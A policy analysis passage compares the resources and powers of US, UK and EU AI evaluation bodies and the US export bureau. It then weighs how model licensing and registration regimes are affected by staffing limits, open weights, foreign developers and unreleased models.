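Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the American and British institutes. The table adds the EU unit that evaluates models and the US bureau that enforces export controls. The bureau's figure is from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| Body | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
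| CAISI, United States | About $15 million in 2026 | None; it relies on voluntary agreements |
| AISI, United Kingdom | Almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff | No direct regulatory power |
| EU evaluation unit | 36 staff in July 2026 | The Commission can inspect models, fine developers and restrict sales |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | $414.2 million for 2027 under a Senate bill | Licenses exports, including chips |

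CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but it played only a minor part in the decisions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. The safety documents for those models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and some of its staff were reporting to the White House. A licensing office in that position would find it hard to convince developers that its decisions were technical rather than political.

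NIST plans to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The work would grow quickly under a plan like ARI's, which covers five areas of risk, from weapons to loss of control. Examining five developers in each area would take 25 examinations per round, even if each developer has only one model. A staff of 36, the size of the EU unit, would have one or two people for each examination and nobody to watch foreign or open models. The examiners would have to include people who can get a model's best performance in a test, specialists in cyberattack and biology, and engineers who understand data center records. ARI expects that the government can keep enough expertise, but doubts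 that it could handle the volume alone as the number of developers grows. Licensed private examiners might eventually share the work.

A register that only collects filings could manage with a much smaller staff.

### Which gap matters to which policy

Open weights mainly weaken licensing, because a license is meant to control who can use a model, and the developer loses that control once the weights are released. A register would still give officials useful information about the model, though an off switch would not stop criminals from using it.

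Foreign developers also weaken licensing more than registration. If one country refuses to license a model and another allows an equally capable one, the refusal mostly delays the first country's own companies. A register with no foreign entries would be incomplete, but officials could fill some of the gaps by testing foreign models that are on sale or available for download.

Unreleased models weaken registration the most if developers have to file only at release, because the register would then miss the models that outsiders know least about. Licenses that apply only to release have the same gap. Legislators could narrow the gap in a register by requiring developers to file before training and update the entry when internal use begins. To close it with a license, regulators would have to approve training runs or internal use, and check what companies do on their own computers every day.
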